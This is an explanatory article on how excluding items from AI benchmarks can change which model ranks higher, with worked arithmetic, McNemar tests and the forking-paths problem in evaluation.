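# Item filtering as a hidden choice in AI benchmark comparisons

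## What is item filtering, and when is it a hidden choice?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that evaluators give to AI models to measure and compare their abilities. Item filtering means excluding some of these items from the score. Benchmark builders, AI companies and independent testers all do it, mostly for sound reasons. Filtering can affect which of two models scores higher, because models rarely succeed and fail on exactly the same items.

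### Items, answer keys, scores and leaderboards

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. The items in SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, are tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one in which a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model gets the report and the project's code and must write a fix. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then grade the fix. One test runs kernS on the same expression and checks the result, and others check that the fix has not broken working features. The item counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

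Other items look like exam questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. One of the computer science questions in HLE sets out a random process on a graph (a network of points and connecting lines) and lists five classes of graph, A to E. The model must pick the class in which the process always settles into an even spread over its possible states, and the answer key is one letter.

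A benchmark score is usually the proportion of correct outputs across the benchmark's items, according to *New Report* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency. A model that solves 300 of 500 items scores 60%. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. For example, the overall index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* draws on nine evaluations. One is the "Hard Subset" of a benchmark named CritPt, so the choice of which CritPt items to keep affects the overall ranking.

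NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions that the test samples. Filtering affects both, because it changes the fixed set and the wider universe that the set can represent. After an evaluator removes the easy questions, the score is evidence about performance on hard ones.

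### Why evaluators drop items

Evaluators filter items for four main reasons. One is that the items are too easy, which is the most common complaint about old benchmarks. An item is easy if all or nearly all models in some reference group answer it correctly. An honest evaluator drops it because it costs money to run and does little to show which strong model is better. Evaluators call a test saturated when the whole test has become this easy. To avoid saturation, *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a Korean-language benchmark, started with about 68,000 questions, removed those that a particular model answered correctly at each of several stages, and kept 3,466. A model used this way is a filter model, and removing whatever it gets right is adversarial filtering. The paper describes this step as common practice and warns that aggressive filtering can distort the original mix of questions. Its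 own check found little distortion, but such a check covers only what the questions are about and doesn't show whether the models would have ranked in the same order without the filter.

Researchers can use the same operation for another reason. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI systems as scientific assistants, left out multiple-choice questions that two filter models both answered correctly, to reduce the risk that a system could answer from what it had learned in training.

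An item is ambiguous if its question, answer key or grading allows more than one defensible verdict, and mislabelled if its answer key is wrong. Evaluators drop both kinds because such items penalise good answers. In a test of factual recall, reputable sources may disagree about the fact, so *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed questions whose sources pointed to more than one answer. In a coding test, the hidden tests may enforce a requirement that the bug report never mentioned.

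An uncompetitive item does not help distinguish the compared models, either because they all fail it or because results on it do not track overall ability. Evaluators measure this tracking with item discrimination, which is how strongly success on the item correlates with success on the rest of the test. The legitimate reason for dropping uncompetitive items is that they make a comparison noisier and more expensive without informing it. One procedure in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) excludes very easy items, items with low discrimination, and items on which nearly every model had the same result.

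Reasonable people can treat the same item in opposite ways. *DatBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, used an AI judge to examine the items that every evaluated model had failed. It removed those the judge flagged as ambiguous, mislabelled or in need of a sharper image, and deliberately kept the others as a sign that the benchmark still had room to measure progress. A rule that removes items on which all models have the same result would have excluded the items that *DatBench* kept.

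Finally, some items will not run. A coding task may depend on software versions that no longer work together, or its tests may need internet access that the evaluator has blocked to prevent cheating. An honest evaluator leaves such items out because a failure would reflect the test setup rather than the model. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI documents its own testing, lists such faults.

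Items are also often filtered for suspected leakage or duplication. If an item was in a model's training data, a correct answer may reflect memory rather than skill. With duplication, the same piece of knowledge counts several times toward the score. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities in a benchmark of 4,326 questions.

These reasons overlap in practice. If no model solves an item, the item may be very hard, its answer key may be wrong, or the evaluation software may be broken. How the item is classified depends on how closely someone checks it.

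### When filtering happens, and who decides

Filtering can happen when a benchmark is built, when someone later cleans it, when an evaluator runs it, and when an analyst analyzes the results. Different people decide what to filter at each stage, and they know different amounts about how the models have answered.

A benchmark's builders are the first to filter its items. They include researchers, the experts who write questions for them, and the reviewers they recruit. Some builders filter without knowing how models answered. *Plan-Bench* (2026), a test of planning from visual scenes, reports that its builders cut 2,580 candidate items to 699 before evaluating any model, using criteria independent of model performance. Other builders know something about the models' results. Two researchers reviewed every item in *ARCH-B* (2026), which tests the understanding of architectural images. They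 knew whether the models' accuracy on the item in an earlier screening had been 0%, 25% or 50%, but could not see which model had given which answer while they formed a first judgement. HLE went much further by making failure by existing models a condition of entry. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed this screening, from more than 70,000 logged attempts.

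Cleaning comes after release, when users have found mistakes or the scores have risen too high. The original builders, outside researchers, or a company whose own models appear on the leaderboard may do it. SWE-bench and OpenAI collaborated on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 items that human annotators checked. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard page, records two rounds of changes to HLE. In 2025 the organisers removed errors that outsiders had reported and questions that a web search could easily answer. A September 2026 version replaced some easy questions with harder ones.

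People who clean a benchmark can usually see how models scored on the old version, because those scores are already public. Haas and colleagues at Google reduced an OpenAI benchmark from 4,326 items to 1,000. When several questions shared a source, they preferred one that three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had all answered wrongly. They also published the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each stage, which is more than most readers get. But these scores alone cannot show whether the researchers watched them while choosing the steps or calculated them at the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both the original and the reduced set, so this uncertainty does not affect who came first here.

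At the third moment, whoever runs the test decides which items to use. This may be an independent evaluator or the model developer's own engineers. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, counts the choice of items among the decisions that make up an evaluation's protocol. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, explains why it leaves out the other 16, and describes such exclusions as fairly common among AI developers. Evaluators often see individual answers as they arrive, and the Network advises them to read the records of failed runs and odd outputs in particular. This helps them find faults, but it also means they scrutinize the items a model fails more than those it passes, and so are more likely to find reasons to exclude the failed items.

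An analyst who filters items after the results are in has the most information. The filter is often based on a full table of each model's right and wrong answers, which allows many ways to decide which items to keep. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) openly compares 14 candidate filters, and the option of no filter, on a pool of 500 items. Five of the 14 differ only in a pair of cut-offs. The widest keeps items that a panel of models passes between 5% and 95% of the time on average, and the narrowest keeps those between 40% and 60%. An analyst could defend any of the five. One safeguard is to choose items using one group of models and compare a different group. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* does this by calculating its item statistics on a separate set of training models.

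### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists faced this problem before AI evaluators did. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions that researchers leave open while they collect and analyse data, such as whether to exclude some observations. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found that most researchers who measured reaction times threw out responses that were "too fast", but that the limit might be 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these limits was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify whichever one gave the result they preferred.

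Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that even a single analysis can mislead, without anyone trying many and reporting the best. Their forking paths are the choices a researcher would have made had the data come out differently. Suppose an evaluator looks at the results, notices that six items seem badly worded, drops them and calculates one score. With other results, the evaluator might have noticed six different items and dropped those with equally good arguments. The published score is therefore one of many that could have been published, which changes how much evidence a narrow win provides.

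One study that Gelman and Loken discuss involved this kind of decision. The researchers measured political attitudes with a short questionnaire, and the effect they were looking for was not statistically significant among American respondents. Two of the questions agreed poorly with the others, and the effect became significant when the researchers removed them. Gelman and Loken accepted that removing the questions might make perfect sense, but objected that the decision depended on the data.

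Researchers can do this without bad faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute the behaviour to ordinary uncertainty about the best decision and a wish for a particular result. Gelman and Loken regretted the word "fishing" because it suggests deliberate searching, and researchers who know they did not search may conclude they are safe from the problem. An engineer who investigates why a new model failed an item, finds a real defect in the item and removes it has done nothing dishonest, but the comparison can still favour the new model if nobody looks as hard at the items the rival model failed.

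### Undisclosed, post hoc and pre-set filters

What a reader can make of a filter depends on whether the evaluator reported it and on when the evaluator chose it.

When a filter is undisclosed, readers can't tell from the published result that items are missing, so they have no reason to ask whether those items mattered. They assume the percentage refers to the whole benchmark and may compare it with another model's score on a different selection of items.

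A post hoc filter is one that the evaluator chose after seeing results. If the evaluator discloses the filter, anyone with the list of excluded items and the answers to them can put the items back and recalculate the score. But readers still can't see which other rules the evaluator would have found equally reasonable if the other model had been ahead. A post hoc filter can therefore be a hidden choice even when every excluded item is on a public list. It may also be entirely right, since some defects become apparent only when models attempt the items.

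A pre-set filter is one the evaluator fixed before seeing any results for the models being compared. It may be a finished list of items, as *Plan-Bench* describes, or a rule to be applied after the models answer, such as dropping every item that all the models pass. Such a rule excludes items based on the results, but the evaluator can't use those results to choose the cut-off.

A filter chosen before a comparison can still be biased. For example, a rule that removes every item one company's model answers correctly can put that model at a disadvantage even if the rule was set months earlier. Readers also cannot easily confirm when a filter was chosen if the only evidence is the evaluator's own account. Preregistration addresses this problem by recording a study's plan with a verifiable date before the results are known.

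## When can dropping items change which model is ahead?

Whether a filter changes which of two models is ahead depends on which of the items where their results differed it removes. Removing even 2% of a benchmark can reverse the order, though removing most of it may not.

### The items that decide the lead

Suppose models A and B attempt the same N items, and each answer counts as right or wrong. Let b be the number of items that only A solves and c the number that only B solves. Together these are the discordant items. An item that both models solve adds one to each total, and an item that both fail adds nothing to either, so only the discordant items create a gap. A's lead, as a fraction of the test, is

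(b − c) / N

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same formula to compare a new method with an old one, calling b the "fixes" and c the "breaks".

In a hypothetical 500-item test, models A and B both solve 340 items, only A solves 35, only B solves 25, and neither solves the other 100. A gets 375 items right (75%) and B gets 365 (73%). A's two-point lead is the ten-item difference between 35 and 25, and the 440 items on which the models agree contribute nothing to it.

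Sixty discordant items is plausible for such a test, if a little low. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for pairs with similar scores, which implies that the discordant share of a test is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. On 500 items, two models near 75% would have about 94 discordant items and two near 90% would have about 45, so fewer items determine the order as scores rise.

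### Dropping items on which the models agree

If an evaluator drops k items on which A and B agree, b and c stay the same and A's lead becomes (b − c)/(N − k). The leading model stays ahead, and its lead grows because the same difference is divided by fewer items.

In the example, dropping 200 of the items that both models solve leaves 300. A then scores 58.3% and B 55.0%, so A's lead grows from 2 points to 3.3. Dropping all 440 items on which the models agree would leave A at 58.3% and B at 41.7%, a lead of almost 17 points, even though neither model's answers have changed.

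This result covers only items on which these two models agree, but a filter for easy items may also drop items on which they disagree. B may be one of the few models that fail an easy item. If A solves it, the item belongs to the A-only group, and dropping it removes one of B's mistakes from the comparison.

### Dropping discordant items

Suppose the filter removes x of the b items that only A solves and y of the c items that only B solves. A's lead changes from b − c to (b − c) − (x − y). The models tie when x − y equals b − c, and B moves ahead when x − y is greater than b − c.

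In the example, removing 11 items that only A answered correctly, or 2.2% of the test, is enough to put B ahead. A then has 364 right answers out of 489 (74.4%) and B still has 365 (74.6%). A filter that removed 30 A-only and 19 B-only items would also put B ahead, with 6 B-only items left to 5 A-only. Removing 20 of each would leave A ahead, 15 to 5. The total number of items removed is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter changes which model is ahead.

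A small filter is very unlikely to be this lopsided by chance. If the evaluator dropped each of the 500 items with a probability of one in ten, regardless of the results, B would overtake A less than once in a thousand tries. If the probability were one in two, B would overtake A about 8% of the time. So when a small filter reverses a lead like this one, the filter is probably related to the models' results in some way.

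Some published leads are much smaller. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the ten open-weight models with the highest scores on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. The sixth and seventh models were 0.08 percentage points apart, or about ten questions.

### How a third model can reverse the order

An evaluator can reverse a ranking without looking at either competitor's answers. Suppose model A is ahead of model B, and the evaluator makes the test harder by using a third model, C, as the filter model and dropping every item that C solves. If C is related to A, perhaps because the same company trained both or both started from the same base model, C tends to succeed where A succeeds. The filter can then remove more of A's correct answers than B's and put B ahead.

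| Group of items | In the full test | C solves, so dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B solve | 340 | 300 | 40 |
| Only A solves | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Only B solves | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Neither solves | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 500 | 340 | 160 |

On the 160 remaining items, A answers 50 correctly (31.3%) and B answers 60 (37.5%). A led by 2 points on the full test but now trails by more than 6.

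The order reverses because C's successes correlate more strongly with A's (0.69) than with B's (0.55), so the filter removed 71% of the items only A solved but 20% of the items only B solved. The table doesn't show that B is better at hard items, even though the filter removed the easy ones. Exactly one of the two models solves each of the 60 discordant items, so by that measure they are all equally hard.

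The cause is clearer when the filter model changes but difficulty stays constant. Each filter model below solves 340 items: 300 that both A and B solve, 30 that only one of them solves, and 10 that neither solves. The filtered tests are therefore the same size and contain the same number of items from each of these three groups. They differ only in how many of the 30 removed items were solved by A and how many by B.

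| Filter model | A-only items dropped | B-only items dropped | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to A (model C) | 25 | 5 | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| Related to neither | 18 | 12 | 35.6% | 33.1% |
| Related to B | 10 | 20 | 40.6% | 28.1% |

Let b and c be the numbers of A-only and B-only items, and let r and s be the shares of each that the filter model solves. After filtering, A's surplus is b(1 − r) − c(1 − s). If r and s are equal, the surplus shrinks but A stays ahead. B overtakes when (1 − r)/(1 − s) is smaller than c/b. With C as the filter model, (1 − r)/(1 − s) is 0.36 and c/b is 0.71, so B overtakes. For two closely matched models, c/b is nearly 1, so B can overtake even if the filter model solves only a slightly larger share of A-only items than of B-only items.

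The extreme case is filtering with one of the models being compared. Dropping everything that A solves leaves 125 items, on which A scores 0% and B scores 20%. Dropping everything that B solves leaves 135, on which B scores 0% and A about 26%. In practice, the model used as the filter would recover a few points on a second run, because language models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, but it would still be at a large disadvantage.

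Related models seem to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. This supports the mechanism only indirectly, because the filter in the example depends on shared successes, while the study mainly measured shared wrong answers.

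The same study gives a reason not to rely on family names when choosing a filter model. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

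Experiments on real models have found the handicap, though its size varies. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that most models dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used their own base model. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found no material effect on its leading model families.

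### How strong is the evidence for a lead?

A statistical test is useful for asking about generalized accuracy, such as whether a lead would hold beyond the benchmark's own items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats those items as a random sample from a much larger population. The standard error then measures how much a score, or a gap between scores, would typically vary from sample to sample.

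The simplest method takes each model's standard error separately and combines them as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). In the 500-item example this gives 2.8 points. It ignores the fact that both models took the same test. Miller recommends working with the difference on each item, which is +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they agree. The standard error of the average difference is the square root of the variance of these values divided by N. For right-or-wrong items it comes to about

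√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

In the example, the standard error of A's lead is about 1.5 points, a little over half the first figure. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −1 to +5 points. This includes zero, so the test does not establish that A is better.

McNemar's test asks the question more directly. If the two models were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

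(b − c)² / (b + c)

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. For a split of 35 to 25, the statistic is 100/60, or 1.67. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good, is about 0.20.

McNemar's test has several versions. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25 here. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from that p-value and gives 0.20. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and found the exact one too cautious. They recommended the mid-p version, whose error rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. An evaluator should choose the version in advance, since a borderline result can depend on it. Kotawala found a 0.46-point gap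 on a 10,042-item benchmark that was significant under the standard version (p = 0.049) but not the exact one (p = 0.054).

The table applies the standard version to each filter in the example.

| Items kept | A's score | B's score | Standard error of the gap | b and c | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 75.0% | 73.0% | 1.5 points | 35 and 25 | 0.20 |
| 300, without 200 that both solve | 58.3% | 55.0% | 2.6 points | 35 and 25 | 0.20 |
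| 60, without any agreed items | 58.3% | 41.7% | 12.7 points | 35 and 25 | 0.20 |
| 489, without 11 that only A solves | 74.4% | 74.6% | 1.4 points | 24 and 25 | 0.89 |
| 160, without those that C solves | 31.3% | 37.5% | 3.4 points | 10 and 20 | 0.07 |

### Why a wider lead adds no evidence

In the first three rows, A's lead grows from 2 points to nearly 17, but the p-value stays at 0.20 because McNemar's test uses only b and c, which are the same in all three. The paired standard error grows almost exactly in step with the lead, so the lead stays at about 1.3 standard errors.

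Fagerland and colleagues also tested a more complex method that does use the agreed items, but it made little difference. In one of their medical examples, with 161 patients, it gave a p-value of 0.034, compared with 0.035 for the mid-p version.

The simpler, unpaired standard error can mislead here. With it, A's lead is 0.7 standard errors on the full test, 0.8 after the evaluator drops 200 agreed items, and almost 1.9 after the evaluator drops all 440. This increase doesn't reflect stronger evidence, because the unpaired formula assumes that the two models' results are unrelated, but on a test made only of discordant items, each success for one model is a failure for the other.

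Dropping items on which two models agree can save money if an evaluator can recognise those items in advance. Kotawala gives a formula for the number of items a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size. For the gap in the example, the test needs about 2,350 items like the original 500, or about 1,400 like the filtered 300. Either way, it would contain roughly 280 discordant items. Filtering also widens the lead, but that is no reason for more confidence.

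The size of a test can mislead in the same way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* gives a hypothetical example with 20 tasks, in which one method solves eight that the other fails and fails one that the other solves. The exact p-value is 0.04, which is stronger evidence than A's 35 against 25 on 500 items. On real leaderboards, gaps of similar size can need very different numbers of questions to confirm. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, seventh place led eighth by 0.91 points, and eighth led ninth by 0.86. Kotawala calculated that confirming the first gap would take 4,628 questions and the second 24,632, twice the length of the test. The second number is higher mainly because the eighth and ninth models agreed with each other less often, though some clustering of their differences by subject also raised it.

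### What the tests cannot correct

When C is the filter model, the lead switches from A (p = 0.20) to B (p = 0.07). Neither lead is significant, so there is no clear winner on either test. A benchmark with four times as many items in the same proportions would make both leads significant, but would not settle which model is ahead. A would lead on the full test by 140 discordant items to 100 (p = 0.01), and B would lead on the filtered test by 80 to 40 (p = 0.0003).

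These results are compatible because the first describes all items of the original kind and the second describes only items that C fails. The statistics are correct for each population, but they can't show which one a reader should care about. If the publisher of the filtered test calls it simply a harder version of the original, readers will think the second result shows how the models compare on harder items in general, when it only shows how they compare on items that C fails.

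The standard error also assumes that items are independent, which is often untrue. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised that number to six.

### Comparing three or more models

Every pair of models on a leaderboard has its own b and c, so dropping an item that doesn't affect one pair may affect another. Suppose model D solves 370 items on the 500-item test, which puts it between A (375) and B (365). The evaluator then drops 200 items that A and B both solved, of which D solved only 185. On the remaining 300 items, D has 185 right answers, A has 175 and B has 165. D moves from second place to first, while A stays ahead of B. To be sure of preserving the whole ranking, an evaluator can drop only items on which every compared model has the same result.

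Comparing more models also raises the chance of a false winner, because four models make six pairs to test and six models make fifteen. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested every pair at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

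Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models with similar scores on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three still did afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another defensible method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cut-off of 0.0033.

Some rankings depend on the choice of models as well as the choice of items. Adding a third model doesn't change the gap in accuracy between A and B, but it can change the gap between their mean ranks, which the analyst calculates by ranking all the competitors on each dataset and averaging each competitor's ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, compared the same two classification algorithms on the same 54 datasets, each time with a different pair of other algorithms in the pool.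 A common test based on mean ranks found a significant difference in seven of the ten pools. Benavoli et al. recommend tests that use only the two competitors' results, as McNemar's test does.

### Averages over categories of unequal size

Many benchmarks score each category of items separately, then average the category scores with equal weight. An item in a small category then counts for more than one in a large category. A's lead becomes the average of each category's (b − c)/N.

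When a benchmark's score is the unweighted average of its category scores, dropping items that both models solve can change which model is ahead. Suppose the 500-item test has a category of 400 items, where A alone solves 30 and B alone solves 18, and a category of 100, where B alone solves 7 and A alone solves 5. A is 3 points ahead in the large category and 2 points behind in the small one, so A leads the average by half a point. If the evaluator drops 50 items that both models solved from the small category, B's two-item lead there grows from 2 points to 4. B then leads the average by half a point, even though A still has ten more right answers in total.

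The choice of average often matters less than it does in this example. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genetic data, ranked 40 models twice, once weighting its 13 categories equally and once pooling all results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988, although some models working outside their training domain were sensitive to the weighting. Even with a correlation that high, models close together in the ranking can swap places.

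### Models scored on different items

The arithmetic above assumes that both models are scored on the same items. Published scores often come from different sets of items, and then dropping items that both models fail can change which model is ahead. Suppose A's developer reports 75% on all 500 items. B's developer finds faults in 14 of the items that neither model solves, leaves them out, and reports 365 out of 486, or 75.1%. B appears to be ahead, but A would have scored 77.2% on the same 486 items.

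Miller notes that an analyst can test the gap between two published scores even if the reports used different random subsets of the questions. This works because random subsets differ only by chance, which the standard error covers. The standard error doesn't account for the advantage a developer gains by leaving out items that its own model failed.

Missing scores can also change which model is ahead, even when nobody has chosen a filter. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) describes how systems increasingly lack scores for whole tasks because the models or the benchmarks are too expensive to run. A system with no score for a hard task can have a higher average than a better system that attempted it.

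The usual remedy is to compare the models only on items both have attempted, which requires item-level results, not just totals. This restores the simple formula, (b − c)/N, but the shared items are themselves a filtered set. If A's runs tend to crash on long tasks and the evaluator treats the crashes as missing results, the shared set will contain few long tasks, and any advantage B has on them will largely disappear from the comparison.

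## How do optional filters produce false winners?

A filter is optional if the evaluator could defend either applying it or leaving it out. One optional filter gives the evaluator two rankings to choose from, so a model that is no better than its rival has two chances to come out ahead and become a false winner. Psychologists have measured how much harm such choices do, and similar reasoning gives figures for benchmarks.

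### Four small choices in psychology

Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect. They drew random numbers for two groups of 20 imaginary participants from the same distribution, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. A researcher who plans a single test gets a false positive 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues then gave the imaginary researcher up to four common choices and counted how many of 15,000 samples produced at least one significant result.

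| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten participants per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three groups | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If the four choices produced false positives independently, the combined rate would be about 36%. It reached 61% because a researcher can combine the choices, for example by dropping a group and then adjusting for gender among the remaining participants. Even with a stricter significance threshold of 1%, combining all four gave false positives in 21.5% of samples. None of the four involves excluding individual participants or trials, the closest equivalent to dropping benchmark items. Simmons and colleagues list such exclusions among the reasons their estimates may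 be too low.

They also ran a real experiment with an impossible result. Students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than students who heard a different song (p = 0.04). The numbers in the short report were all true, but it mentioned only 20 students and an adjustment for their fathers' ages. The full report disclosed 34 students, a third song whose listeners the researchers had left out, and a check for significance after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

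### Why a single analysis can be enough

The forking paths that Gelman and Loken described can mislead even a researcher who runs only one analysis, because a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with the other datasets that chance could have produced.

Gelman and Loken compare two studies of women's menstrual cycles that appeared in the same psychology journal in 2013. One study, about clothing colours, compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days. The other, about voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. Both reported significant results. Each team could have used the other's rule and cited published research to justify it. Gelman and Loken accept that neither team tried many analyses in search of a significant result, but they doubt that either would have used the same rule if the data had been different. They ask why researchers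 who had settled their analysis in advance would not preregister it.

An evaluator who expects model A to win might look for faulty items only if A trails on the full benchmark. A then gets two chances to win, one on the full benchmark and one after filtering, even though the evaluator never compares several filters.

### How often one filter changes the leader

We can calculate the size of this advantage in a simple case. Suppose A and B are equally able, and an optional filter unrelated to either model removes a fifth of the discordant items. A's lead on the full test is the sum of its leads on the kept and dropped items. The kept items contribute 80% of the variance, so the full and filtered leads have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.894.

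When there are many discordant items, both leads roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. For two such quantities with correlation ρ, the probability that one is positive and the other negative is arccos(ρ)/π. If the filter drops a share f of the discordant items, the probability that the leader changes is therefore

arccos(√(1 − f)) / π

If models A and B are equally good, a filter that drops a fifth of the items changes which one leads 14.8% of the time. In half of those cases, B leads on the full test and A leads on the filtered one. An evaluator who reports whichever version favours A can therefore show A ahead 57% of the time, instead of 50%.

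The normal approximation leaves out ties, which are common on small tests. If there are exactly 60 discordant items and the filter drops 12 of them, A is strictly ahead on the full test 45% of the time and on at least one of the two versions 52% of the time, so the gain is still about seven percentage points.

A longer benchmark doesn't reduce the 15% probability for equally able models, because that probability depends only on the share of discordant items that the filter drops. The probability is 7% if the filter drops one in twenty and 25% if it drops half. An optional filter that drops a fifth of the discordant items also raises the chance that at least one version shows a significant lead for either model, from 5% to about 7%.

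The 15% is an average over all the leads that chance might produce, and most reversals happen when the lead is tiny. If A's lead on the full test is half a standard error, a filter that drops a random fifth of the items reverses it about 16% of the time. The same filter reverses a lead of one standard error 2% of the time, and the lead in the earlier example, where A won 35 discordant items and B won 25, under 1% of the time. This fits Gelman and Loken's observation that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem when real differences are large and measurements are precise.

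But many leaderboard gaps are very small. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models across six benchmarks, and found a median gap of 0.17 standard errors. By the same calculation, dropping a random fifth of the items in each benchmark would reverse a gap of that size about 37% of the time.

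### Why more filters help less than they seem to

Each additional optional filter gives A another chance to come out ahead. In the table, each filter independently drops a random fifth of the items, and the evaluator can also report the full test. For comparison, the third column shows what would happen if every version of the test used completely different items.

| Optional filters | Some version puts A ahead | Same, if versions shared no items | Some version gives either model a significant lead |
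|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 57% | 75% | 7% |
| 2 | 63% | 88% | 9% |
| 5 | 71% | 98% | 13% |
| 10 | 77% | over 99.9% | 17% |

The second column rises more slowly because the versions share most of their items and so usually agree on the leader. If two filters each drop a fifth of the test, the two versions they produce have at least three quarters of their items in common. The second filter adds less when it overlaps more with the first. The chance of finding a version that favours A stays at 57% if both filters drop the same items, but it is 61% if they share half of their dropped items and 63% if they share none. Simmons and colleagues made the same point about outcome measures, noting that a researcher who tries two measures can get more false positives when the measures are less closely correlated.

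Yang and Chen analyzed the case of a company that privately tests several variants of a model and submits the best. They used 27 as a reference number because Meta had tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Under their assumptions, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The range is wide because nobody outside the company knows how similar the variants are. Similarly, a reader who learns that an evaluator considered ten filters still needs to know how much those filters overlapped.

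Filters also combine with other choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists decisions about the prompt, the model's settings, the number of retries, how to read the answers and which measure to report, and notes that the possibilities multiply. Five filters, four prompts and three ways of reading answers give 60 possible comparisons. Results may vary more across these 60 than across the five filters alone, because a new prompt can change the models' answers, while a filter only changes which answers count.

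### Evidence from machine learning

The 15% calculation is hypothetical, but machine-learning researchers have found in real data the conditions that make false winners likely. The studies from 2020 and 2021 tested systems that are now obsolete, so their exact figures don't describe current systems. Later work has found similar problems in current benchmarks.

Many benchmarks are too small to reliably detect the differences that people report from them. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. On MRPC, a language test with 1,725 items, a new model needed a true advantage of about 1.6 percentage points over the best existing model for an 80% chance of detection. Published papers claimed an average improvement of 0.6 points. The researchers predicted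 that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. They also warned that a significant result from an underpowered test is more likely to exaggerate the true difference or get its direction wrong.

This problem persists. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 pairwise comparisons on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard fell short of the same 80% standard. Yang and Chen compared only neighbouring models, and 391 of their 394 pairs failed a looser criterion, ordinary statistical significance. The two results differ mostly because the researchers chose different pairs, and neighbours are close by definition.

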